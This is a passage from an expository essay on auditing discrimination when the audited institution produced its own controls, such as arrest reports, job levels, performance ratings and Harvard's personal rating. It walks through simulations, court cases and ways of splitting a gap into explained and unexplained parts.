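The first condition is that, among arrested people with the same recorded facts X, the decisions the prosecutor would make under either perceived race are unrelated to the race she actually perceives. The second is overlap, meaning that for every combination of recorded facts, an arrested person has some chance of being Black and some chance of being white. If both conditions hold, the auditor can calculate the gap in charging rates within each combination of facts and average the gaps, weighting each by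 its share of arrests.

Gaebler and colleagues tested this on simulated data. One of their settings works as follows. Officers see 30% of white people and 20% of Black people dealing drugs, while 30% of white people and 40% of Black people have an earlier drug conviction. Officers arrest 40% of the people they see dealing and 10% of the rest, plus 20 points in each case if the person is Black. Their reports allege dealing for 80% of arrested people who were dealing and 20% of those who were not, plus 10 points if the person is Black. The prosecutor charges 20% of arrested people, plus 40 points for a conviction, 20 points for a report of dealing and 20 points if the person is Black. These settings imply:

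| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests per 1,000 people seen | 190 | 360 |
| Share of arrested people who were dealing | 63% | 33% |
| Share of arrest reports that allege dealing | 58% | 50% |
| Share of arrested people charged | 43.6% | 66.0% |

The raw gap in charging is 22.4 points. Controlling only for convictions gives 18.4 points, because white arrestees more often have a report of dealing against them. Controlling for both convictions and the report gives 20 points, which is exactly the effect of the prosecutor's own discrimination. The auditor doesn't need to know who was really dealing, since the prosecutor doesn't know either. Across 25 settings with different amounts of discrimination, the estimate that controlled for the report stayed accurate however biased the arrests were. Without the report, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 1% to 30% of the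 simulated data sets.

With the same settings, the prosecutor charges about 238 of every 1,000 Black people whom officers see. She would charge 166 if she alone ignored race, and 74 if the officers also treated these people as they treat white people. An audit limited to the narrower question can correctly attribute 72 charges to the prosecutor's own use of race and still miss the 92 that come from biased arrests and reports.

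### When subset ignorability fails

The condition fails if the prosecutor relies on something that is missing from the auditor's file and differs between the groups. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of witness statements that are more often available in white people's cases. They therefore treat the problem as ordinary omitted-variable bias at the second stage.

Gaebler and colleagues applied the method to 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic white people in one large American county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black arrestees and 50% of the white ones. With controls for criminal history, the alleged offense and other facts, the rate for Black arrestees was 0.8 percentage points lower, with a confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. The data did not include some of the evidence prosecutors saw, such as forensic results. An omitted factor as strong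 as criminal history could not have reversed the sign of this estimate, but one as strong as the alleged offense could have. In the extreme case of an omitted factor as strong as everything in the file except the alleged offense, the true gap could exceed 13 points. The paper concludes that race had a limited effect on charging in that county, which is reasonable if no omitted factor was that strong.

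The use of force is a harder case. One officer decides both whom to stop and whether to use force, often within seconds. Gaebler and colleagues accept that it is hard to imagine changing the civilian's race between the two decisions, though they think it is sometimes possible, as when a driver's license shows a name the officer didn't expect. The data are also harder to get. The prosecutor's information is mostly on paper, so an auditor may be able to get it, but nobody can get a full record of what made an officer suspicious.

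Both conditions matter in the example with 2,000 encounters. If the auditor doesn't know which stops were serious, subset ignorability fails, because stopped white civilians were all in serious encounters and a third of stopped minority civilians were not. If she does know, subset ignorability holds, and she correctly finds no gap among the serious stops. But overlap fails for the minor stops, because officers stopped no white civilians in minor encounters. She can therefore report only on the serious stops, even though officers discriminated in the minor ones.

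The two groups of researchers disagree less than it may seem. Gaebler and colleagues estimate a quantity that is the same, in notation, as one that Knox and colleagues considered but set aside because they thought the conditions for it were implausible in policing. Gaebler and colleagues show that those conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary. The remaining dispute is about whether a given file contains enough of what the second decision maker saw. Files may come close for charging decisions, but probably don't for decisions to use force.

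They also point out that Knox and colleagues' broader measure itself starts only when an officer sees a civilian, and the officer may be on that street because of who lives there. Knox and colleagues likewise warn that their approach holds such deployment decisions fixed.

### What selected records can identify

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2021), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, warn that an average effect among stopped people can mislead even if an auditor estimates it perfectly. In one of their examples, 1% of encounters involve a minority civilian. Officers stop 10% of people whatever their race, another 6% only if they are minority civilians, and another 5% only if they are white. They use force on 11% of the minority civilians they stop and 10% of the white ones. Both stages disadvantage minority civilians on average, and the effect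 over all encounters is 0.26 points against them. Yet the effect among stopped people is about 2.6 points against white civilians, because almost everyone in the records is white and officers would have let about a third of them pass if they had been minority civilians. (The note prints this effect as −0.0039, the figure before dividing by the share of encounters that end in a stop.) Knox and colleagues' second assumption rules out stops that happen only if the civilian is white, so it excludes this case.

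Zhao and colleagues prefer a ratio, the risk of force in an encounter if the civilian is a minority member divided by the risk if the civilian is white:

risk ratio = (ratio of force rates among stops) × (minority-to-white ratio among stops) / (minority-to-white ratio among encounters)

In the example with 2,000 encounters, the first ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. There are 1.5 minority civilians for every white civilian among stops, and equal numbers of each among encounters, so the risk ratio is 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125. This matches the ratio of 90 cases to 80. The formula doesn't require the second or third of Knox and colleagues' assumptions, and the auditor doesn't need to know what share of encounters end in a stop.

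She does have to know the racial mix of encounters. In New York, the force ratio among stops for Black civilians compared with white ones was 1.29 before the adjustment and between 13.6 and 32.3 after it, depending on the survey used to estimate encounters. None of the surveys counted encounters. One covered residents of the New York metropolitan area and another was national. If police patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily, they will see more Black civilians than such surveys suggest, and the difference will be included in the ratio as discrimination. Zhao and colleagues call the surveys crude approximations and acknowledge that the estimates may be too high. The adjusted figures are good evidence that 1.29 is too low, but weak evidence for any particular number.

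Huang, Beck and Antonelli (2024), in *Causal inference and racial bias in policing*, tried to better estimate who is on the street by using anonymous cell phone data on movement between precincts. Zhao and colleagues had found much higher risk ratios in precincts with few Black residents, but this pattern became far weaker once the analysis accounted for movement. The phone data came from 2019, at least six years after the stops, though commuting patterns had changed little. Huang and colleagues also compared Black civilians across precincts, and estimated that they were 1.38 times as likely to experience force where 20% of residents were Black as where 80% were. Among stopped people alone, the trend was reversed. The researchers rejected the second-stage effect for their purposes because it ignores discrimination in the decision to stop.

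Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre (2026), in *Post-treatment problems*, define the effect among encounters that would lead to a stop if the officer perceived the civilian as a minority member. If there are no anti-white stops, race has no effect on force during a stop in any other encounter, so the auditor can divide the effect over all encounters by the share that would lead to such a stop. In the example, that is 1 point divided by 0.30, or 3.3 points again. With stop records alone, the auditor knows only that the effect lies between the recorded gap and that gap plus the white force rate. Here that range is −10 to 30 points, so the auditor can't tell from the records which group is worse off.

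The missing information is a count of encounters by race. For traffic stops, Knox and colleagues suggest getting this count by taking a random sample of cars passing highway cameras and matching their license plates to police records.

Even a full count of police encounters leaves out an earlier decision if members of the public decide whom the police encounter. Han, Miller and colleagues (2024) added emergency calls to the analysis in *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems*. In New Orleans they found an apparent bias against white civilians, possibly because callers over-reported incidents involving minority civilians. If many calls about Black residents are unfounded, police will take action on a smaller share of those calls. This explanation depends on assuming that race and crime are unrelated once the analysis accounts for social and economic context,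 and the data did not include whether anyone had committed a crime.

### Sentencing

US federal sentencing guidelines recommend a range that depends largely on the offense of conviction and the defendant's criminal history. Many studies of racial disparity compare defendants with the same recommended range or the same charge. This control makes sense for studying how judges sentence the cases that reach them. But prosecutors choose the charges, and some charges carry a mandatory minimum sentence.

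Rehavi and Starr's *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (2014) instead starts from the offense for which police arrested each person. Gaebler and colleagues describe it as one of the most comprehensive investigations of the subject, covering nearly 40,000 people from arrest to sentence. Rehavi and Starr found that Black defendants received sentences almost 10% longer than comparable white defendants arrested for the same crimes. Prosecutors' initial charges explained most of this gap, especially charges that carry mandatory minimum sentences. The odds of facing such a charge were 1.75 times as high for Black arrestees.

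Controlling for the charge would remove the part of the gap that comes from charging decisions, just as controlling for the grade did with the loan officer. An auditor who reported only that result might clear the judges without having examined the prosecutors.

A study that starts from the arrest has the same limitation one step earlier. If police arrest Black people on weaker evidence or record a more serious offense for the same conduct, it will not count this as a disparity when it controls for the arrest offense.

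### Mortgages

Most American mortgage lenders run an application through an automated underwriting system before deciding. The best-known systems come from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many of the loans. These systems do not use race. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022), Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo studied lenders' denials using data on credit scores, debts and the system's recommendation. Minority applicants were less likely to get a favorable recommendation. Recorded risk factors explained most of the gaps in denials between minority and white applicants, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained.

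The researchers also used the recommendation to test for omitted variables. The system cannot see an applicant's race, so if its recommendations differ by race among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, it must be using other information that the researchers lack. They found signs of such information and concluded that it accounts for at least part of the remaining 1 to 2 points.

This design is suited to testing whether lenders treat applicants with the same recommendation differently. Its upper estimate of the difference is a point or two, which is small compared with what earlier research had suggested. It can't show whether the recommendations themselves were justified, because that would require evidence on repayment. The recommendation is also not fully independent of the lender if loan officers influence what goes into the system. For example, if an officer helps some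 applicants correct their files before submitting them, controlling for the recommendation would hide that help.

### Who produced the control?

The auditor should first name the decision she is auditing, then ask whether the person or institution that makes it also produced the control. If so, she should leave the control out, or at least not treat the gap it removes as justified. If an earlier stage produced the control, she can use it as long as her data include what the later decision maker saw and she limits her finding to the later stage. For example, an arrest report comes from an earlier stage in an audit of a prosecutor, but from the audited institution itself in an audit of the police.

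When a lender buys credit grades from an outside company, the grades are still part of the lender's decision, because the lender chose them and decided how much weight to give them. They therefore do not count as an earlier stage in an audit of the lender.

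## How have courts treated ratings and grades made by the accused institution?

American courts have argued over such controls since the 1970s, mostly in cases about pay. A worker who sues under Title VII may offer a regression of salary on sex or race that controls for education and experience. The employer often replies that the regression should also control for job level, academic rank or performance rating, which the employer assigned. Lawyers call such a control a "tainted variable" if it may reflect the employer's discrimination.

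### Job level and academic rank

*Title VII, Multiple Linear Regression Models, and the Courts* (1983), a law journal note on the early cases, separates job classification from job level. Classification is the type of work, such as engineering or secretarial work, and the wider labor market largely determines what each type pays. Level is a person's rank within the firm, which depends on the employer's hiring and promotion decisions. A regression that controls for level therefore tests only whether people at the same level earn the same.

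In *Agarwal v. Arthur G. McKee & Co.* (1977), minority employees of an engineering firm said that discrimination had kept them out of the top six of its seventeen salary levels. Their regression, which controlled for education, experience and professional registration, showed that minority employees earned $251 a month less than others. The court rejected the regression because it omitted job position and salary grade. It preferred the firm's figures, which showed no significant gap within positions such as draftsman and senior draftsman. But the workers hadn't complained about pay within positions, and the firm's figures could have looked the same even if it had promoted people unfairly.

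In *Valentino v. United States Postal Service* (1982), the plaintiff's regression covered a headquarters staff that ranged from lawyers and engineers to secretaries, but it did not control for occupation. The appeals court found this unconvincing, though it did not fault her for leaving out job level.

Academic rank is a harder case because it looks like a measure of scholarly merit. In *Presseisen v. Swarthmore College* (1977), women on the faculty presented regressions in which men earned more, but the gap disappeared after controlling for rank. The court saw that rank could conceal unfair promotions, but accepted the control because it had already rejected the women's claim about promotions. The 1983 note points out that the court had found only that the evidence on promotions was unreliable, not that the promotions were fair. A professor's rank also depends on the level at which they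 were hired, and the court was troubled that Swarthmore had never appointed a woman directly to a senior rank.

Courts have disagreed about whether to presume that an employer's ratings and disciplinary records are fair when there is little evidence either way. In *James v. Stockham Valves & Fittings Co.* (1977), an appeals court rejected a control for merit ratings because the supervisors who gave them were overwhelmingly white. In *Coates v. Johnson & Johnson* (1982), a trial court accepted a control for disciplinary records because nobody had shown that the company disciplined people unfairly.

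In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the Supreme Court made it easier for plaintiffs to use regressions as evidence of discrimination. The case concerned the pay of Black employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service. The plaintiffs' regressions controlled for education, tenure and job title, but the lower courts refused to accept them as proof because they left out other factors. The Supreme Court held that a regression can help to prove discrimination without including every measurable factor. A missing factor normally affects how much weight the regression deserves, not whether a court may consider it.

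*Bazemore* leaves open which missing factors matter. The 1983 note had proposed that an employer's objection to a missing factor should succeed only if the groups differ on that factor, discrimination has not tainted it, and adding it removes the gap or makes it statistically insignificant. In a case against a union of operating engineers, for instance, adding factors such as skills and refused jobs cut the racial gap in work from 109 hours a year to 79, and the court let the plaintiffs' regression stand.

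### What proves taint?

The Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) enforced Executive Order 11246, which from 1965 forbade federal contractors to discriminate. OFCCP's *Interpreting Nondiscrimination Requirements of Executive Order 11246* (2006) required investigators to leave a factor out of their pay regressions if it was tainted by discrimination, but they needed proof of discrimination in the factor itself. A change in the race or sex coefficient when they added the factor did not count as proof.

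The standards took this rule from several appeals court decisions. In *Morgan v. United Parcel Service* (2004), Black managers wanted to leave past pay out of a regression of current pay. The court called this "bootstrapping" because their only evidence that past pay was discriminatory was the racial gap that appeared when they left it out. In *Smith v. Xerox* (1999), a case about layoffs, the court said the regression should have included the company's performance scores, since nobody had shown they were tainted. In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York*, the court asked whether discrimination had tainted rank at that particular college, and upheld a finding that it had not. The women's studies of rank omitted important factors, while the college had persuasive evidence of fair appointments and promotions.

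The reasoning in *Morgan* is sound but incomplete, because a shrinking coefficient can't show that the control is legitimate either. A court that includes a rating because nobody has proved it tainted is applying a rule about who bears the burden of proof, so the resulting finding of "no disparity" depends on that rule as much as on the data.

OFCCP was warier of pay grades. In the late 1990s its investigators had compared everyone in the same grade, on the theory that an employer who puts two jobs in one grade considers them similar in value. The 2006 standards rejected this method as a basis for alleging discrimination, since people in one grade may do different work. Investigators had to read job descriptions and interview employees to find out who was comparable. In principle this also stopped an employer from defending a pay gap with its own grades. No such check applied to performance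 ratings, which stayed in the regression unless an investigator could prove they were tainted.

Testing for taint by comparing the groups' average ratings can produce both false positives and false negatives. Suppose women at a firm perform at an average of 3.4 on a five-point scale and men at 3.6, and supervisors rate everyone accurately. The average ratings then differ by 0.2 without any taint. Now suppose women perform at 3.6 and men at 3.4, but supervisors take 0.2 off every woman's rating. Both groups' ratings average 3.4, so they look fair. If each point is worth $5,000 in pay, the average woman earns as much as the average man, and a regression that controls for the rating shows no gap. But each woman earns $1,000 less than a man who performs equally well.

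An auditor can also run a regression with the rating as the outcome, controlling for experience, output and other factors. This catches crude bias, but any remaining gap between groups could come from a factor the regression omits, and the other controls may be biased too. She needs a measure of performance that the suspected raters did not produce.

The employer usually holds any records that could provide such a measure. In *Trout v. Hidalgo* (1981), women at a Navy data center earned $2,200 to $3,500 a year less than men with similar education and service. The Navy objected that the regression ignored the type and quality of their experience, but it had told the women that much of the information they requested was unavailable. The court counted the missing information against the Navy. In *Key v. Gillette Co.* (1982), another court faulted the plaintiffs for using age in place of experience,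 although the company's personnel files were incomplete. The 1983 note supports the approach in *Trout* because the *Key* approach can reward an employer for keeping poor records.

### Ratings of potential

In *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2022), Benson, Li and Shue studied about 30,000 management-track employees of a large North American retail chain, whose supervisors rated their current performance and their potential. Women received higher performance ratings than men but lower potential ratings, and were about 14% less likely to be promoted. The difference in potential ratings accounted for 30% to 50% of the promotion gap.

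An auditor who controlled for potential ratings would therefore have removed a large part of the measured gap. But the lower ratings given to women were not accurate forecasts. Women went on to perform better than men who had received the same potential rating, including those close to the margin of promotion, and even women who had outperformed their forecasts continued to receive low potential ratings. This weakens a defense the company could have offered for the control, that promotion should depend on potential.

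This is much better evidence of taint than a difference in average ratings, because it compares each forecast with later performance. It isn't fully independent, since supervisors also rated that performance. If the performance ratings were also biased against women, the potential ratings underestimated women by even more than the study suggests.

### The Oracle case

In January 2019 the Labor Department accused the software company Oracle of underpaying women, Black and Asian employees at its California headquarters. According to Seyfarth's *OFCCP Takes Aim at Oracle's Hiring and Compensation Practices* (2019), the agency's regressions showed significant pay gaps even after controlling for job title, career level, specialty, tenure, estimated earlier experience and other factors. The agency said Oracle caused the gaps by using people's previous salaries to set starting pay and by "channeling"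 women, Black and Asian employees into lower-paid jobs.

These controls fit the first accusation better than the second. If Oracle did steer women into lower-paid jobs, a regression that controls for job title and career level misses most of the effect on their pay. The agency therefore needed separate evidence of how Oracle assigned jobs and levels. A regression without those controls would have captured the effect of steering, but Oracle could have objected that it compared people who did different work.

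An administrative law judge ruled for Oracle in September 2020. He found that the agency's statistics did not compare employees who did similar work, and that the agency had not proved its steering claim. The ruling does not establish that Oracle assigned its levels fairly.

The agency withdrew its 2006 standards in 2013. A 2018 directive generally let investigators start from an employer's own job structure if it was reasonable, but they could still reject tainted factors. President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 in January 2025, and the Labor Department stopped enforcing it within days. Title VII still covers most contractors, so a worker can make the tainted-variable argument in court, but federal reviews of contractors' pay under the order, which didn't require a complaint, have ended.

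### Pay categories in Europe

The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 also relies on groups that the employer draws up. Employers must report the gender pay gap for each category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value, and must define these categories by objective, gender-neutral criteria, including skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions. If women's and men's average pay in a category differs by 5% or more, and the employer neither justifies the difference nor corrects it within six months, it must carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives.

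Because the categories are based on the content of the work, an employer can't put nurses and technicians in separate groups merely because it has always paid them differently. But unfair promotion can still go undetected under the directive. If a company promotes men more readily than equally good women, the promoted men do have more responsibility, so they belong in a higher category. Pay within each category may then be equal. Employers must also report the overall pay gap, which would show the difference but not its cause.

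The directive gave member states until June 7, 2026 to put these rules into national law. It requires the first reports, from employers with at least 150 workers, by June 7, 2027, so as of late 2026 there is little evidence of how employers will define their categories.

### The personal rating at Harvard

The best-documented dispute over an accused institution's own ratings concerns college admissions. In 2014 the group Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard, claiming among other things that it discriminated against Asian American applicants. Harvard's admissions officers gave each applicant an overall rating and separate ratings for academics, extracurricular activities, athletics and personal qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness. On each scale, 1 was the best score.

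The plaintiffs hired the economist Peter Arcidiacono to testify, and Harvard hired the economist David Card. *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022) later presented a version of the plaintiffs' analysis. Kinsler had also worked for the plaintiffs as a consultant. *Rebuttal Report of David Card, Ph.D.* (Card, 2018) gives Harvard's side.

Reporting only the total disparity would not have avoided the problem. Leaving aside recruited athletes, applicants with family or donor connections, and children of faculty and staff, Harvard admitted 5.13% of Asian American applicants and 4.89% of white ones. But the Asian American applicants had much stronger academic records, and Arcidiacono and colleagues found a large penalty against them after controlling for academic qualifications.

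Whether to control for the personal rating then mattered a great deal. Among white applicants, 84% of those admitted had a personal rating of 2 or better, compared with 18% of those rejected. Asian American applicants did at least as well as white applicants on most of Harvard's ratings, but only 17.6% of them got a 2 or better on the personal rating, compared with 21.3% of white applicants.

The economists' preferred models differed in other ways too:

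| | Arcidiacono | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Personal rating | Left out | Included |
| Athletes, legacies, donor-linked applicants, staff children | Left out | Included |
| Six years of applicants | One pooled model | A separate model for each year |
| Parents' occupation, intended career, staff interview | Left out | Included |
| Estimated effect of being Asian American | −1.02 percentage points | −0.05 points, not statistically significant |

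A penalty of about one percentage point is large at a college that admits about one applicant in twenty. According to Arcidiacono and colleagues, the typical Asian American applicant's chance of admission would have risen by 19% if Harvard had treated them as white. Adding only the personal rating to their model cut the penalty by 47%, to 0.54 points. They consider the smaller figure a plausible lower bound and the larger one the better estimate.

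Each figure is right under a different assumption. If officers marked Asian Americans down because of race, controlling for the rating hides part of the discrimination, and collider bias may hide more, so 0.54 is too small. If officers rated everyone fairly and the groups differed in what their essays and letters showed, leaving out the rating causes omitted-variable bias, so 1.02 is too large.

The two economists agreed that an analysis should leave out variables directly influenced by race. Both excluded Harvard's overall rating because officers could consider race when they assigned it. *Brief of Economists* (Keane, Fang and colleagues, 2018), filed in support of the plaintiffs, quotes Card as writing that excluding variables "directly influenced by the variable of interest" is "a well-accepted practice". The two economists disagreed about whether race had influenced the personal rating.

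### Evidence on both sides

After controlling for hundreds of characteristics, Arcidiacono and colleagues estimated that Asian Americans' odds of a high personal rating would have been 20% higher if officers had treated them as white. They also found that, among applicants in the top tenth academically, 22% of Asian Americans received a high personal rating, compared with 30% of white, 34% of Hispanic and 47% of African American applicants. The groups were in the same order on the overall rating, and Harvard acknowledged that race affected that rating. The gaps were much smaller on the other ratings.

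Card replied that the regression behind the 20% figure left out much of what admissions officers read. It had no measure of the personal essay, and it reduced long letters from teachers and counselors to single scores. He also accused Arcidiacono of inconsistency. In similar regressions, Asian Americans had unexplained advantages on the academic and extracurricular ratings, which Arcidiacono attributed to strengths the data did not record. Card thought it implausible that Harvard would favor a group on two ratings and penalize it on a third.

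Arcidiacono answered that Asian Americans were stronger on the recorded factors behind all these ratings, so they were probably stronger on the unrecorded ones too. He would therefore expect any unexplained gap to be positive, and a negative one would need some other explanation. This reasoning holds if the unrecorded factors resemble the recorded ones, but Card pointed out that the missing information was mostly personal, not academic. When Arcidiacono controlled for school and neighborhood background and the scores from teachers, counselors and alumni in his own regression, the coefficient for Asian Americans shrank from −0.547 to −0.391. More information of that kind might have shrunk it further, though nobody can tell by how much.

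Even the claim that white applicants had stronger non-academic records depended on which applicants the economists counted. Card included athletes, legacies and the other special groups, and found that 12.0% of white applicants and 7.8% of Asian Americans were in the top tenth on non-academic factors. Removing the personal rating and the direct advantage of belonging to a special group narrowed the gap to 10.6% and 9.4%. Arcidiacono and colleagues excluded the special groups and found almost no difference. Their sample seems the better guide to how Harvard treated most Asian American applicants, since more than 97% of them belonged to none of these groups. Card objected that all applicants compete for the same places, and that excluding the groups that show no penalty is a way of finding a penalty among the remaining applicants.

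Card also tried to remove any bias from the ratings. He used Arcidiacono's regressions to predict each applicant's academic, extracurricular and personal ratings without an effect of race, then replaced the real ratings in his own model with these predictions. The estimated penalty against Asian Americans grew slightly but remained statistically insignificant. Two of his choices make this result less reassuring. He gave each applicant the single most likely rating, which discards much of the detail because most applicants score a 3 on the personal scale. He also adjusted all three ratings together, so removing Asian Americans' unexplained advantage on the academic and extracurricular ratings would have offset some of the correction to the personal rating.

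Harvard's alumni interviewers also gave personal ratings, which were somewhat more independent of the admissions office. Keane and colleagues note that the racial gap in the alumni's ratings was less than half the gap in the admissions officers' ratings, although the alumni usually met the applicants and the officers interviewed only about 2% of them. In *Brief of Professors of Economics as Amici Curiae* (2020), filed in support of Harvard, Akerlof, Baum and colleagues answer that alumni judge a short conversation, while officers also read essays and recommendations. The two groups may therefore disagree without either being biased. Arcidiacono and colleagues found no gap between Asian American and white applicants in similar ratings at the University of North Carolina. That makes a real difference in personal qualities less likely, but there could still be one among Harvard's applicants.

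The economists' briefs also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof when the data can't settle the question. Keane and colleagues would accept an omitted-variable objection only if someone shows that the missing factor affects the rating and differs by race. Akerlof and colleagues would have an auditor include any factor the institution actually used unless there is a compelling reason, apart from the patterns in the data, to leave it out. They rely on testimony from admissions officers who said they did not consider race when assigning personal ratings. Sincere testimony is fair evidence against a deliberate policy, but it is weak evidence against bias that the officers didn't notice in themselves. Harvard's written instructions did not tell application readers to ignore race in the personal rating until shortly before the trial.

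### What the courts decided

The district court ruled for Harvard in 2019. Akerlof and colleagues report that the court found both economists' approaches "econometrically defensible". It agreed with Card on including athletes and legacies and on modeling each year separately. It considered his model both with and without the personal rating. The court saw a reasonable basis for leaving the rating out, because race might have affected it, but thought that including it made the analysis more comprehensive.

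With the rating, Card's model showed no significant penalty. Without it, the model showed a penalty that the court described as slight and well below one percentage point. Arcidiacono and colleagues stress that this penalty was statistically significant even with all of Card's other choices. Akerlof and colleagues answer that it was insignificant in five of the six years if the model doesn't let the effect of race vary with whether an applicant was disadvantaged, a feature the court had taken from Arcidiacono. But testing each year separately makes a small penalty harder to detect, so five insignificant results don't show that there was no penalty.

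The court concluded that the disparities did not result from racial animus or conscious prejudice. This was a judgment about intent, so the testimony mattered as well as the regressions. The appeals court upheld the ruling in 2020 and found no clear error in how the judge had handled the statistics.

In 2023 the Supreme Court reversed, holding that Harvard's consideration of race in admissions was unlawful. It didn't need to decide which economist was right about the personal rating. The majority cited the appeals court's finding that considering race had reduced the number of Asian Americans admitted by 11.1%. That figure compares Harvard's class with one chosen without regard to race, so it includes the effect of preferences for other groups and doesn't show whether officers marked Asian Americans down relative to white applicants.

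### Evidence that could have settled it

Harvard could have tested the rating directly by giving new readers a sample of old Asian American applications, half of them unchanged and half with names and other cues altered to suggest a white applicant. The test would use real files, so Harvard would not have to invent applicants in the detail that admissions offices review, which Arcidiacono and colleagues consider impractical. If about a fifth of applicants get a high personal rating, roughly 2,700 files of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points. Harvard received about 40,000 applications from Asian Americans over the six years in the case.

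Some essays, such as one about a family's immigration, can't be altered convincingly for this test, and readers who know they are in a study may take more care than usual. A simpler version would remove the cues and check whether the gap between the groups shrinks. Readers outside the university could also rate complete files, which would answer the objection that alumni saw less than the officers did. None of these methods would detect bias in the recommendation letters. The district court found that teachers and counselors had described Asian American applicants' personal qualities less favorably, and an officer who rated those letters faithfully would have passed on any bias in them.

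Later performance could also help, as it did with the retail chain's ratings of potential. A researcher could ask whether Asian American students turned out to be better classmates or leaders than white students with the same personal rating. But Harvard could observe only the students it admitted, few of whom had low personal ratings, and colleges don't keep good records of kindness or courage.

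## What does splitting a gap into explained and unexplained parts show?

People who argue over controls often end up citing the percentage of a gap that a control explains. Adding the personal rating cut Arcidiacono's estimate of the Harvard penalty by 47%, so someone could say that the rating "explains" nearly half of it. Social scientists have standard methods for dividing a gap into explained and unexplained parts.

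The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published one in *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates* (1955). Sort the members of groups A and B into categories, such as loan grades. Let s be the share of a group in a category, and r the rate at which members of the group in that category get the outcome. Then, summing over the categories:

total gap = Σ (s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>) × ½(r<sub>A</sub> + r<sub>B</sub>) + Σ (r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>) × ½(s<sub>A</sub> + s<sub>B</sub>)

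The first sum is the part of the gap due to different characteristics, and the second is the part due to different outcomes for people with the same characteristics.

In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a regression version for studying pay. The analyst fits Y = α + βX in each group, where X might be years of experience and β is then the return to a year of it. With bars for averages:

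Ȳ<sub>A</sub> − Ȳ<sub>B</sub> = β<sub>A</sub>(X̄<sub>A</sub> − X̄<sub>B</sub>) + [(α<sub>A</sub> − α<sub>B</sub>) + (β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub>)X̄<sub>B</sub>]

Economists call the first term the explained part and the bracket the unexplained part, which they often interpret as discrimination. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) show in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that the two methods give the same result only in special circumstances, such as when the analyst uses a single yes-or-no characteristic and averages the two groups' coefficients.

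### Explained is not the same as justified

The loan officer who follows the grade approves 80% of High applicants and 20% of Low ones, and the share of applicants graded High is 20 points larger in group A than in group B. If the characteristic is the grade, the explained part is 0.20 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.12, which is the whole 12-point gap. If the characteristic is the applicant's true strength, the explained part is zero because half of each group is strong, and all 12 points are unexplained.

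Both calculations are correct. *Explained* means only that the groups differ on the chosen characteristic and that the characteristic is correlated with the outcome. Neither calculation can show whether the characteristic justifies the outcome.

Grant reviews at the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH) show how easily this can mislead. From 2009 to January 2025, reviewers scored each application from 1 (best) to 9 on five criteria, such as its approach and its significance, and gave it an overall score. *NIH peer review* (Erosheva, Grant and colleagues, 2020) compared applications from Black and white scientists with the same career stage, field, type of degree and so on. The Black scientists' overall scores were 0.47 points worse. Controlling for further facts about the applicants and applications reduced the gap to 0.35 points, and controlling for the five criterion scores reduced it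 to 0.01.

The criterion scores therefore explain nearly all of the gap, but the same reviewers assigned them. Erosheva and colleagues asked whether reviewers combine the criteria differently for Black applicants, and their result is good evidence that any such difference contributes little to the gap. But they write that the criterion scores "absorb rather than mitigate" the disparity, and they do not treat the result as showing that the review is fair.

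### The choice of reference group

The Oaxaca-Blinder formula above values the difference in characteristics at group A's coefficients. An analyst could equally use group B's, and the answer may change. Take the reviewer who approves only 80% of strong B applicants. Between Low and High, his approval rate rises by 56.6 points in A and 38.5 points in B. The total gap is 5 points, and it splits as follows:

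| Coefficients used | Explained by grade | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's | 11.3 | −6.3 |
| Group B's | 7.7 | −2.7 |
| Average of the two | 9.5 | −4.5 |

The last row is Kitagawa's version, and its unexplained part is the grade-adjusted gap calculated earlier for this reviewer. In a pay study, choosing a standard means assuming what employers would pay everyone if they stopped discriminating. Men's returns are a natural standard if employers underpay women, but women's returns are better if employers overpay men.

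Analysts sometimes split the unexplained part further, into a difference in starting points (the α terms) and a difference in returns (the β terms). The sizes of these two parts mean little, because they depend on which category is coded as zero. With group B's coefficients, the unexplained −2.7 points consist of −12.7 from starting points and +10.0 from returns if Low is coded as zero, but +5.5 and −8.2 if High is.

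### The order of the controls

Many studies with several controls add them one at a time and credit each with the fall in the gap when it is added. The credit then depends on the order. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (Jackson and VanderWeele, 2017) examined the wages of American men in their early forties. Black men earned 0.41 less than white men on a logarithmic scale, or about a third less. Controlling for childhood circumstances, such as the mother's education and household income, reduced this gap to 0.30, and adding scores on an aptitude test reduced it to 0.11. In that order, childhood circumstances explain 0.11 and test scores explain 0.19. But test scores alone reduced the gap to 0.13, so if they are added first, they explain 0.28 and childhood circumstances explain only 0.02.

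The economist Jonah Gelbach proposed a method that does not depend on the order in *When Do Covariates Matter?* (2016). The analyst runs one regression with all the controls and credits each control k with:

(coefficient on k in the full regression) × (difference between the groups in k)

This is the formula for omitted-variable bias, applied to every control at once. The credits add up to the total reduction in the gap. For the wage data, Jackson and VanderWeele's estimates imply credits of about 0.27 for test scores and 0.03 for childhood.

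But Gelbach's method can attribute part of a gap to a system's own grade when that part comes from something earlier. Suppose that 70% of applicants in A and 50% in B have a clean payment history. The model gives a High to 80% of A applicants with a clean history and 30% of the other A applicants. It marks B applicants down, giving a High to 70% of those with a clean history and 20% of the rest. Overall, 65% of A and 45% of B get a High. The officer who follows the grade approves 59% of A and 47% of B, so the gap is again 12 points.

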